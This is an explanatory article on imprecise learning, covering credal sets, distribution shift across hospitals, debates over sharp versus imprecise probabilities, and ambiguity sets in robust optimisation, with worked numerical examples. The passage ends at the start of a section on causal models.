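# Imprecise learning: training with a set of candidate distributions or objectives instead of one precise target

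## What does a learner normally aim at, and what does imprecise learning change?

In ordinary machine learning, someone collects examples, fixes a number for how bad each kind of error is, and lets an algorithm search for the model that makes this number smallest on average. The average is taken over a single probability distribution, which represents the population the model has to serve. Imprecise learning replaces the single distribution, or the single objective, with a set of candidates and leaves the final choice to the model's user rather than its trainer. The name comes from *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the approach for models used in places where nobody collected training data. The idea of reasoning with sets of probabilities is decades older.

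### Risk, and how a learner minimises it

Take a model that reads a scan and predicts whether a mass is malignant. Write X for the scan, Y for the truth and m for the model. A *loss* ℓ(m(X), Y) puts a number on each outcome, in the simplest case 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of the model is its expected loss under the distribution P that produces the patients:

R(m) = E_P[ ℓ(m(X), Y) ]

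With the 0–1 loss this is just the error rate. Nobody knows P, however. What the learner has is n past cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and so the learner minimises the average loss on those instead:

R_emp(m) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(m(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), and it remains the textbook starting point. In *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) build their summer-school lecture on it and add the usual warning that a low average loss on the training cases does not guarantee a low risk. If the class of candidate models is too flexible for the amount of data, the chosen model may fit the past cases closely and still do badly on the next patient.

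The guarantee comes from an assumption, namely that past and future cases are independent draws from the same P (the "IID" assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Muandet (2025), in *Imprecise Generalisation*, gives the resulting bound for a finite class of models H whose losses lie between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(m̂) − R(m*) < B · √[ (2 log(2|H|) + 2 log(1/δ)) / n ]

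where m̂ is the model that ERM picks and m* is the best model in the class. To get a feel for it, suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. Then 10,000 cases put the chosen model within about 0.046 of the best one, and a million cases put it within 0.005. Under this assumption the learner's ignorance has a simple cure, which is more data.

Under the IID assumption, future patients come from P, so the learner (the party that trains the model) and the operator (the party that uses it and bears the consequences) both want a low risk under P. Singh and colleagues point out that this assumption has historically come with a second one, that learner and operator coincide, which people often overlook.

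### When the next hospital is different

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. *Distribution shift* means that the distribution in use differs from the one in training. Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the relation between scan and diagnosis stays the same. Under label shift, the share of malignant cases changes. Under concept shift, the relation between scan and diagnosis changes.

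There is plenty of evidence of this problem in medicine. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the causes (disease prevalence, referral patterns, scanners, laboratory assays, coding habits) and describes worse performance at a new site as expected. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested several models on two outside datasets. All did worse than on internal data, and their AUC, the probability that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, fell by 0.12 on average. The size of the drop varies a lot. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed only six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. In one, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, while in another, which tested the model on an older group of trauma patients, the share of unaffected people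 whom the model correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

Shift alone does not call for anything imprecise. If the learner knows that the model is going to one particular hospital with distribution Q, the risk there equals an average over the old patients in which each counts Q/P times, P and Q being the probabilities of such a case at the two sites:

R_Q(m) = E_P[ (Q(X, Y) / P(X, Y)) · ℓ(m(X), Y) ]

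Under covariate shift, the learner can estimate these weights from unlabelled scans, provided that every kind of patient at the new hospital also appears at the old one. Muandet calls this a *precise learner*, since it still has exactly one target, now Q instead of P.

When nobody can specify Q, the learner faces what Singh and colleagues call *generalisation uncertainty*, which they distinguish from the data uncertainty in the bound above. Another million scans from the training hospitals would shrink the bound but give the learner no information about which hospital will buy the software.

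### Three hospitals and three models

Suppose a learner has trained three models, f, g and h, on data from hospitals A, B and C. A model's *risk profile* is the list of its risks on each training domain. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Plain average | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| g | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
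| h | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Model f is best by the plain average, but g is best by the worst case because f is wrong more than half the time at hospital C. Both rules are reasonable, and the data don't determine which one to use.

Now suppose the future patients are a mixture of the three populations, with shares w_A, w_B and w_C that add up to 1. If the shares are unknown, every such mixture is a candidate, and together the mixtures form a *credal set*, which is a closed, usually convex, set of probability distributions that all count as admissible. (A set is convex if it contains all the blends of any two distributions in it.) An expected value over such a set K becomes a range. The *lower expectation* is the smallest expected value that any distribution in K gives, and the *upper expectation* is the largest. For the risk of f they are 0.10 and 0.60, for g both are 0.30, and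 for h they are 0.35 and 0.40.

There are infinitely many mixtures, but only the three hospitals need to be checked. An expectation is linear in the shares, so its highest and lowest values occur at the corners of the set, which here are the hospitals themselves. Quaeghebeur (2026) states this result for closed convex sets in general in *Imprecise probability foundations*.

Written out, the risks under a mixture are:

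- f: 0.10 + 0.50 · w_C
- g: 0.30
- h: 0.35 + 0.05 · w_C

Whatever the shares, g's risk is at least 0.05 lower than h's, so an operator who knows nothing about the next hospital can still rule out h. The choice between f and g depends on the share of patients like those of hospital C, with f having the lower risk below 40% and g above it. The operator can't tell from the table which side of 40% the next hospital falls on.

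Under a credal set K, one model ranks at least as high as another only if its risk is no larger under *every* distribution in K, a rule Singh and colleagues take from earlier work on sets of probabilities. The resulting ranking is a partial order, which is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. A precise learner has only one distribution in K and so can compare any two models, which is why ERM can aim for "the best" model. More pairs can be ranked when K is smaller. For example, if an operator can vouch that patients like those of hospital C will never exceed 30%, K shrinks, the risk of f is at most 0.25 throughout it, and f now ranks above g.

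Two options can be unranked without being equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a small improvement to one option breaks a tie between equally good options but need not settle a comparison between unranked ones. For example, if the risk of f were 0.01 lower at all three hospitals, the improved model would beat the old f. But its crossing point with g would only move from 40% to 42%, so the improved model and g would still be unranked.

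Comparing the ranges is not enough either; the options have to be compared under each distribution. Quaeghebeur's slides have an example with eight blood samples and a cheap test that cannot tell group A from group B. Five samples are "A or B", one is AB and two are O. The first treatment has effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O; the second has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Both treatments have a lower expectation of 0.425 and an upper expectation of 0.4875. Yet the first treatment's expected effectiveness is 0.0625 higher than the second's if all five unclear samples are B, and 0.0625 lower if all five are A.

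### Distribution, objective, label

So far, only the data distribution has been left open. The learner's objective was fixed, to minimise the expected loss, but the patient population over which to take that expectation was not. A learner can also leave the objective or the label open. It helps to keep these three cases apart, because the word "imprecise" is used for all of them.

Two operators who know the exact mix of patients may still disagree about the objective, because one cares about the average patient and the other about the few for whom the model does worst. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates attitude to risk from uncertainty, with one parameter for aversion to bad outcomes and another for the set of models that remain plausible. The 2024 proposal does not separate them. Any sensible way of combining the three hospital risks amounts to weighting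 the hospitals, so choosing a rule looks like choosing a mixture. The plain average weights the hospitals equally, and the worst case puts all the weight on hospital C. However, the worst-case mixture can't be specified before seeing the model, because a model that did worst at hospital A would move all the weight to A.

The label can be imprecise even when the distribution of patients and the objective are precise. Majority voting gives the same label to a scan that all five radiologists call malignant and a scan that only three of the five do. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, replace each scan's label with a credal set, such as "malignant with probability at least 0.7". On a scan with that label, a model that answers "malignant" has an expected 0–1 loss between 0 and 0.3. Averaging such ranges over all scans gives a lower and an upper risk for the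 model, even though the distribution of scans is fixed. Wang and Chau then train two output layers on a shared network, one to minimise the upper risk and one to minimise the lower, and return every blend of the two predictions. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, by contrast, uses only the upper end, because it minimises the worst risk over a set of distributions. Earlier work with credal labels mostly used the set during training and then returned one ordinary prediction, whereas the 2026 method keeps the disagreement among annotators visible in the output.

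*Imprecise Label Learning* (2023) sounds similar to imprecise learning, but it keeps a precise target. It deals with noisy, partial and missing labels by assuming that each case has one precise label, which the learner cannot see and estimates during training.

Open distributions and open labels can also interact. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) pair every plausible population with every plausible way of labelling it, instead of merging both into one large set. They separate the two for a practical reason, which is that a shift in patients calls for adapting the model, while disagreement among annotators calls for better annotation. But they also find that the population controls how much the disagreement matters. If two radiologists disagree only about dense tissue, their labels will nearly match at a hospital that rarely sees it and differ much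 more at one that sees it daily. In their simulation, the shift between two populations stayed the same size, but the distance between the full distributions of inputs and labels jumped once the populations moved into the region where the annotators disagreed.

### The proposal of 2024 and its ancestry

In Singh and colleagues' motivating example, an engineer trains a model for doctors' software on data from hospitals across Europe, without knowing whether the doctors will work in Europe or somewhere else. The engineer could guess how cautious the doctors are and train accordingly. Asking them is expensive or impossible, and the answer may change when a different doctor uses the software. Singh and colleagues therefore propose training one model that takes a second input, a number λ for how averse to risk the user is, which the doctor sets when using the model. The engineer then doesn't have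 to pick a distribution from the credal set. At λ = 0 the model should behave like the one with the best average risk (f, in the table), and near λ = 1 like the one with the best worst case (g). They train it with an algorithm called imprecise risk optimisation, which works on the whole range of λ at once.

By this standard, much existing work on unfamiliar domains counts as precise, including methods that start from a set of distributions. A learner who always minimises the worst case has made a cautious choice on the doctor's behalf. In the blog post *Imprecise Learning*, Singh (2024) compares the situation to buying a present for a friend whose wishes you don't know. Handing over the raw data, so that users can train their own model, is like giving cash. It gets them what they want, but it burdens them and may breach privacy. The proposal is closer to offering a selection of presents,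 though Singh admits that it needs more computing. Singh and colleagues also assume that the operator, here the doctor, knows how to state a λ, and they acknowledge that eliciting such a preference is a challenge of its own.

The vocabulary is much older than the algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* starts its history with John Maynard Keynes, who doubted in 1921 that any two probabilities can always be compared. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the subject in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and later books. He coined the term "credal set" and insisted that these sets be convex, because someone torn between two distributions should not rule out the mixtures of them. Levi would have objected to the word "imprecise". He kept it for people who have a definite probability in mind but cannot state it exactly, and used "indeterminate"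 when the evidence supports no definite number. The learner with three hospitals is in the second position, because the engineer has no definite value of w_C in mind. "Imprecise" became the umbrella term anyway, largely through the statistician Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its fullest theory.

A research community formed around this work, with its own conferences since 1999, and machine learning gradually drew on it. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau et al. (2026) place the 2024 proposal in a line of research from classification with incomplete data in the early 2000s to ensembles of neural networks that output credal sets. They call the whole area imprecise probabilistic machine learning. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) notes that some credal sets in this area describe doubt about where the data come from,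 as in the hospital table, while others describe doubt about a single prediction, as in Wang and Chau's classifier. There is now a university course on the subject, CISPA's *Imprecise Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026), which covers topics from the philosophy of probability to large language models.

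## Why leave the target open instead of using the best single guess?

An engineer who doesn't know which hospital will buy the software can guess and train for that guess. Most learners are trained this way, usually with equal weight on every training hospital. Advocates of imprecision object to equal weighting and to the more sophisticated Bayesian versions of the guess. Advocates of a precise target have good answers to some of these objections, and a few objections of their own.

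### Ignorance that more data does not reduce

Muandet describes a precise learner as doing two jobs at once, choosing which distribution to target and finding the model that does best under it. More data helps only with the second. If the learner expresses all its uncertainty as single probabilities, its ignorance about which distribution to target looks the same as its ignorance about which model is best.

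The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar problem with two coins. You have seen a hundred tosses of the first, and about half were heads. You have never seen the second tossed and know nothing about its bias. Your best single guess for the probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, although you have evidence only for the first. A credal set distinguishes the two coins by using exactly 0.5 for the first and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

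A Bayesian can reply that the difference shows up after another toss. Suppose you start with a uniform distribution over each coin's bias. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises your probability of heads for the first coin from 0.5 to 0.505. For the untossed second coin, a single head raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. So the precise model does reflect how much evidence you have. The encyclopedia grants this, but points out that the model gives you no reason to prefer betting on the first coin now, although many people do.

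The economist Daniel Ellsberg made that preference famous in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. The pattern makes sense for a cautious person with a credal set, because the preferred bets have known chances of 1/3 and 2/3, while the chances of the others could be as low as 0 and 1/3. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because some experiments found the pattern to be less common than people had assumed, and it may come from a reasonable suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. The preference may also be a mistake, even if it is common.

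### A uniform distribution is also an opinion

Someone who knows nothing about the next hospital might try to stay neutral by treating all possibilities as equally likely. Singh and colleagues reject this with an argument from section 5.5 of Walley's 1991 book, that a uniform distribution expresses a definite judgement of equal belief and so can't stand for having no judgement. (They use it against spreading the training effort evenly over all values of λ.)

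The trouble is easiest to see when the same unknown can be described in two ways. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses a quantity X and its inverse 1/X. The encyclopedia adds a real case from climate models, where the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. If the time is between 1 and 2 hours, with every value equally likely, the chance that it is under 80 minutes is 1/3. The same range of times corresponds to rates between 0.5 and 1 cloud-depths per hour, and a time under 80 minutes corresponds to a rate above 0.75, the upper half of that range. If every rate is equally likely instead, the chance is 1/2.

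The same problem arises with the three hospitals. The risk of model f was 0.10 + 0.50 · w_C, where w_C is the share of patients like those of hospital C, and the risk of g was 0.30 everywhere. Two engineers with the same evidence can both try to be neutral and still choose different models. One treats the three hospitals alike and expects w_C to be 1/3, which gives f a risk of 0.27, so she picks f. The other treats w_C as the only unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and expects it to be 1/2. This gives f a risk of 0.35, so he picks g.

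Precise probabilists have tried to find a rule that singles out the right neutral distribution. One candidate is to maximise entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, but the result depends on how you describe the problem. The philosopher Jon Williamson accepts this and argues that the choice of description already encodes some evidence. Harold Jeffreys proposed another rule, which derives the prior (the distribution held before seeing data) from how strongly the data will depend on the unknown. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, object that Jeffreys's priors change when you re-describe the unknown. This is a mistake, because Jeffreys designed the rule so that describing the unknown as X or as 1/X would give matching answers. Their other objection, that the rule violates the likelihood principle,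 is fairer, because the prior depends on which experiment you plan to run. Two engineers with the same question but different study designs would start from different priors, even though both priors are meant to express ignorance.

### Averaging over possible hospitals

A Bayesian can avoid committing to one value of w_C, usually by using a hierarchical prior, or *second-order distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible distributions. Singh and colleagues, citing section 5.10 of Walley's book, argue that if probabilities are supposed to guide action, a second-order distribution reduces to one ordinary distribution, so a learner who assumes a second-order distribution returns to the IID assumption.

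The first half of this is easy to check. If w_C is random, the expected risk of f is 0.10 + 0.50 · E[w_C], and only the average value of w_C matters. However elaborate the second-order distribution is, the engineer picks the same model as someone who is certain of that average. (This holds for an engineer who minimises expected risk. One who minimises, say, the risk at the worst tenth of hospitals would need the whole second-order distribution.)

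The second half goes too far, because two beliefs with the same average can lead to different choices once data arrive from the new hospital. Suppose one engineer is certain that w_C is 0.3, and another thinks it is either 0 or 0.6, with equal probability. Both expect f to have a risk of 0.25 and install it. Then six of the first ten patients are of the hospital C kind. The second engineer can now rule out 0, which means that w_C is 0.6 and f's risk is 0.40, and switches to g. The first attributes the six patients to chance and keeps f. The two beliefs are therefore equivalent for an engineer who has to ship one finished model, but not for one who can still adjust it.

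This ability to learn is a large part of the case for hierarchical priors. Manchingal and colleagues, who want AI research to move to credal sets and related tools, concede that such priors could solve some of the problems they raise, though at a high computing cost. Credal sets, meanwhile, can fail to learn at all. Take the coin of unknown bias again, and let the set contain every Beta distribution over its chance of heads. (A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which work like heads and tails already seen.) After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

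(a + 60) / (a + b + 100)

Each member of the set updates on the tosses in the ordinary way. But a and b have no upper limit, so the set always contains members whose answers stay close to 0 or close to 1, and the range is still 0 to 1 after the tosses. Philosophers call this the inductive learning problem, and Lyon (2017) discusses it as an objection to imprecise probabilities.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model addresses this kind of problem by fixing a + b at a small number. If that number is 2, the same 100 tosses narrow the range to between 0.588 and 0.608. The choice of 2 is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters less as tosses accumulate.

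### Elga's two bets

A Bayesian can also always reach a decision. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities, even when the evidence gives little guidance. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% seems a sensible answer for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga asks what someone with such a range should do.

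Let H be any claim for which your range is 10% to 80%, such as rain tomorrow. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets earns you $5 whatever happens, so it makes no sense to refuse both. If you have a single probability p for H and care only about money, you will always take at least one. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 60%, and bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40%. But with your range, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Each bet is better than refusing under some distributions in the set and worse under others, so it seems that you may refuse A, then refuse B, and give up a sure $5.

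Elga considers four repairs and rejects them. First, you could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%. A ticket worth $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you, but if the evidence is too thin for an exact probability, it is surely too thin for an exact price. Second, your range could shrink when you act, so that refusing A leaves you at 60% to 80% and makes B attractive. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain, which is absurd. Third, you could refuse A only while planning to accept B. Fourth, you could count the pair of refusals as irrational although each one is fine. Elga answers the last two with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she is offered B, her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same whether or not she has refused A, so her refusal should make no difference.

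The argument still persuades people. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, relies on it to set aside the view that we have no impartial reason to prefer one action over another.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the argument doesn't defeat one well-known rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A person who follows this worst-case rule and thinks ahead will accept A. They know that they would then accept B too, because accepting it guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves an expected value that could be as low as −$5. If they refused A, they would also refuse B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing.

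Chandler proves that this works for any range, provided that you are sure you will remain rational, remember your choice and keep the same view of H. More permissive rules still let you refuse both bets. One such rule excludes an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution in the set, which is close to the partial order that left f and g unranked. The 2024 proposal is less exposed to this problem, because an operator who sets λ is in effect guarding against the worst mixture in a set whose size depends on λ.

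Other replies question the argument's premises. Chandler notes that Elga invites the reader to agree that refusing both bets must be irrational, but gives no independent reason for it. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person makes a series of choices. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) avoids the conclusion by treating an imprecise probability as vague in the way that "tall" is vague.

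### When learning something widens the range

The worst-case rule can require you to pay to avoid information, a drawback that Elga's errata also mention. This happens because of *dilation*, in which learning the answer to a question widens your range for a claim, whatever the answer is.

Suppose a friend tosses two coins where you can't see them. The first is fair. The second lands heads with an unknown probability b, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Your friend tells you only whether the coins landed the same way up. The standard rule for credal sets updates every distribution in the set separately, which gives

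P(first coin heads | same) = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b

P(first coin heads | different) = 0.5(1 − b) / (0.5(1 − b) + 0.5b) = 1 − b

Before the message, your probability for the first coin was exactly 0.5. Afterwards it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever message you get.

Suppose a bet costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the first coin landed heads. Before the message, it is worth 10 cents to you. After either message, its lowest expected value is −30 cents, so you refuse it under the worst-case rule. If you expect this, you should be willing to pay your friend up to 10 cents not to send the message. A Bayesian whose prior for b averages 0.5 still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after the message, and takes the bet. More generally, free information never lowers the expected value of a precise Bayesian's decisions, since the Bayesian can always ignore it.

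The same arithmetic applies in medicine. Suppose a mass has a 0.5 probability of being malignant, and software gives the right verdict with unknown probability b, whether or not the mass is malignant. If the verdict is "malignant", the doctor's probability of malignancy goes from 0.5 to the whole range of possible values of b. An unvalidated second opinion can do more harm when the doctor is more cautious.

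Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. According to Chandler, Roger White found dilation counterintuitive in 2010, while James Joyce argued the same year that the concern was unwarranted. Bradley also defends imprecise probabilities against the objection in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty. One defence starts from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's warning that the range for a single claim leaves out much of what the set contains. In the example, your probability that *both* coins landed heads ranged from 0.05 to 0.45 from the start. The message links the two coins, so your existing ignorance about the second now affects your probability for the first.

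That explains the widening well enough, but you would still pay the 10 cents, because the worst-case rule combined with dilation leads you to. Under the more permissive rules you may still take the bet after the message, so you don't have to pay, but those rules also let you turn down Elga's sure $5. A defender of credal sets therefore has to accept one of these two odd results.

### Who should make the choice?

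Even if Elga is right that everyone should have a sharp probability for everything, the engineer and the doctor may have different ones. Elga says the argument does not single out one correct probability for a given body of evidence. So the engineer still has to decide whose probabilities, and whose attitude to risk, to build into the model.

In their practical case for imprecision, Singh and colleagues argue that a precise choice at training time works only if the learner fully understands what the operator needs, or if the operator has the data and enough statistical knowledge to train the model themselves. Otherwise the operator, such as a doctor, inherits the attitude to risk of the engineer who trained the model, probably without knowing it. Muandet proposes dividing the work, so that the learner does the learning and the operator makes the decisions.

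An economist has since studied a similar division mathematically. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks whether a prediction algorithm should have its user's preferences built into training or applied afterwards. In the basic model the outcome is yes or no, its base rate is known, and preferences are the costs of a false alarm (c_FP) and a miss (c_FN). One option is to weight the two errors differently in training. The other is to train with a *proper scoring rule*, a way to score forecasts under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, and to let the user act whenever the predicted probability reaches

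τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If learning were unconstrained, training with a user's preferences built in could lead to the same decisions as training without them. In practice, limited data, limited model size and the usual penalties on complexity make it harder to tell cases apart. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, building preferences into training weakens the incentive to learn these distinctions. The predicted probabilities then move closer to the base rate, and the user can't recover the lost distinctions. Preference-free training is therefore at least as good for every user who maximises expected utility, whatever their preferences.

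A variant of Gans's example, with invented numbers, shows why. Half of the patients have a tumour. A missed tumour carries a loss of 7 and an unnecessary biopsy a loss of 3, so the doctor should biopsy when the probability of a tumour is above 0.3. A preference-free model gives half of the patients a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The doctor biopsies only the second group, and the average loss per patient is 1.0. A model with the preferences built in moves the two probabilities closer together, to 0.35 and 0.65. Both are now above the threshold, so the doctor biopsies everyone and the average loss rises to 1.5.

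This result depends heavily on its conditions. When the learner builds in preferences by weighting the two errors, the key condition holds only if neither weight is greater than 1. An engineer might naturally leave the weight on false alarms at 1 and raise the weight on misses to 5, but this violates the condition, and the model may then become *more* informative. Gans also assumes at first that users handle probabilities perfectly and without effort. In an experiment that Gans cites, radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, although they knew that the predictions were well calibrated. A further theorem shows that when using a probability takes effort, building in the preferences can be better if the effort saved is worth more than the information lost. A simpler display, such as a few risk bands, might save the same effort without changing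 the training.

So Gans supports the claim that the engineer should leave the doctor's preferences to the doctor, at least when the doctor can apply them. But the theorem doesn't support credal sets. The doctor in the model receives one calibrated probability, based on one known base rate, and the basic setting doesn't include doubt about the next hospital, so a precise Bayesian could adopt the whole scheme. Gans also keeps preferences out of training, whereas the 2024 proposal by Singh and colleagues trains with the full range of them. They have reason to, because moving a threshold on the output of f can adjust for how bad a miss is but generally can't turn f into g, since the two models have learned to do well on different patients.

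Gans's analysis of language models comes closer to this problem. Developers often tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the outputs people prefer more likely. Outputs have to meet several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which users weigh differently. Gans proves that if users' favourite outputs differ, tuning a model hard for one set of weights does worse on average than waiting to learn a user's weights and then picking the best of the untuned model's outputs. Waiting leaves the objective itself open, as in imprecise learning. The comparison favours waiting, though, because it ignores the effort of searching for the best output.

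### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that nobody knows the next hospital and that a doctor will eventually use one model on one patient. They disagree about the weights behind that choice. To a Bayesian, the weights are beliefs, so if you install f rather than g to keep the expected risk low, you are acting as if w_C were below 40%. On this view, you may as well say so and use the same number next time, because then your choices are consistent and you never pay to avoid information. On Walley's view, the evidence may not determine whether w_C is above or below 40%. If you then adopt a number so that you can choose a model, that number is a decision, and it would be misleading to report it as something you learned from the data.

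How much this matters in practice depends on whether the choice can wait. An engineer who is also the user and needs a model today will end up with one model on either view. If the choice can wait for a doctor who knows the local patients and can turn that knowledge into a λ, it can use information the engineer never had. A Bayesian also has good reason to wait for that information. But the Bayesian expects the doctor to have a probability for w_C when choosing, however little is known about the patients, while a defender of credal sets thinks the doctor may reasonably have none.

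## Where does the set of candidate distributions come from, and how large should it be?

In the hospital example, the credal set was every mixture of three patient populations. An engineer with other data or background knowledge would build a different set, and might then prefer a different model. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) explains that no model can do well on arbitrary new domains, so someone has to choose a set, and every set expresses an assumption about which domains might turn up. Ordinary IID learning makes the strongest assumption because its set contains only the training distribution.

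### Mixing the training domains

For d training domains with distributions P₁, …, P_d, the set of all mixtures is

K_mix = { Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ : wᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 }

Here the engineer assumes that the next hospital's patients are a mixture of patients from the known hospitals. The known hospitals may differ in their patients, in how scans relate to diagnoses, or in both, and the set covers any such difference that already appears among them. But the set can vary in at most one direction per hospital, however many pixels a scan has. With three hospitals, the set is a triangle, and a new hospital with a scanner that none of the three has will almost certainly fall outside it.

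The operator could choose the weights directly. Singh and colleagues decided against this because the weights are hard to interpret, and an operator might put most of the weight on domains where the model does well. They use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead, which at level λ is the mean of the worst 1 − λ share of the risks. This equals the risk under the worst mixture in a smaller set:

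K_λ = { Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ : 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 / (d(1 − λ)), Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 }

So λ caps how much of the next population can resemble any one hospital. With three hospitals, λ = 0 gives a cap of 1/3, so the set contains only the equal mixture. At λ = 1/6, where models f and g tied, the cap is 40%. From λ = 2/3 upwards there is effectively no cap, and the set contains every mixture. A doctor who believes that at most half of the local patients resemble those of hospital C can set λ = 1/3, but the same cap then applies to hospitals A and B.

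### Staying close to the training data

An engineer with data from a single hospital has nothing to mix. Singh and colleagues suggest treating each past patient as a separate domain, so that the risk profile becomes a list of individual losses. Their other suggestion is to draw a ball around the empirical distribution P̂, which gives every past case the same probability:

K_ball = { Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ ε }

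This would take more work, because their method needs a finite list of risks, so someone would have to pick out some of the ball's extreme points. Using the ball means assuming that the new distribution lies within ε of the old data, as measured by the distance D, and the choice of D matters as much as the choice of ε. If D is relative entropy, the usual ball contains only reweightings of cases already seen. If D is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, the ball also contains distributions that include patients slightly different from any in the data.

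A third option is *ε-contamination*, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

K_ε = { (1 − ε)P + εR : R any distribution }

Here the engineer assumes that a share 1 − ε of future cases will come from the familiar distribution P, while the rest could be anything. The worst R puts all its probability where the loss is largest, so the upper risk is

(1 − ε) · E_P[loss] + ε · (largest possible loss)

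To apply this to the hospital table, let P be the equal mixture of the three hospitals, and suppose each model always misreads some conceivable kind of scan, so that the largest possible 0–1 loss is 1. In the last two columns, R can only be a mixture of the three hospitals.

| ε | f, R unrestricted | g, R unrestricted | f, R from the three hospitals | g, R from the three hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
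| 0 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.303 | 0.335 | 0.283 | 0.300 |
| 0.30 | 0.487 | 0.510 | 0.367 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

With unrestricted contamination, f does better than g for every ε below 1, because both models get the same worst-case term and a larger ε only narrows the gap. With contamination from the three hospitals, the order reverses at ε = 0.10. An engineer therefore has to consider what the unfamiliar cases could look like as well as how many there might be.

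### One quantity with two names

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, make use of a link between two fields that often study such sets separately. Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) call the set an ambiguity set. Their worst-case risk over it is the upper expectation:

sup over Q in K of E_Q[loss]

A learner who uses DRO with a closed convex set therefore minimises an upper expectation, and any credal set from the older literature can define a training objective. Minimising the upper expectation is only one way to choose a model when the candidates disagree, and the identity doesn't show whether the learner should use it.

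Chen and colleagues also use the link to compare three neighbourhoods of a distribution. The first, contamination, adds a share ε of bad cases. The second removes up to a share ε of the best cases, which gives CVaR at λ = ε. The third, the *total variation* ball, allows both changes, and no event's probability may change by more than ε. Its worst case is (1 − ε) times that CVaR plus ε times the largest loss. The same ε therefore gives a different degree of caution in each neighbourhood. For f, with only the three hospitals possible and ε = 0.10, the upper risk is 0.285 from removing good cases, 0.300 from adding bad ones, and 0.317 from doing both.

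### Causal models and collections of data sets

Someone who knows how the data arise can go well beyond mixtures. A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and some noise, and an *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) takes as candidates all the distributions that valid interventions would produce:

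K_causal = { P^e : e is a valid intervention }

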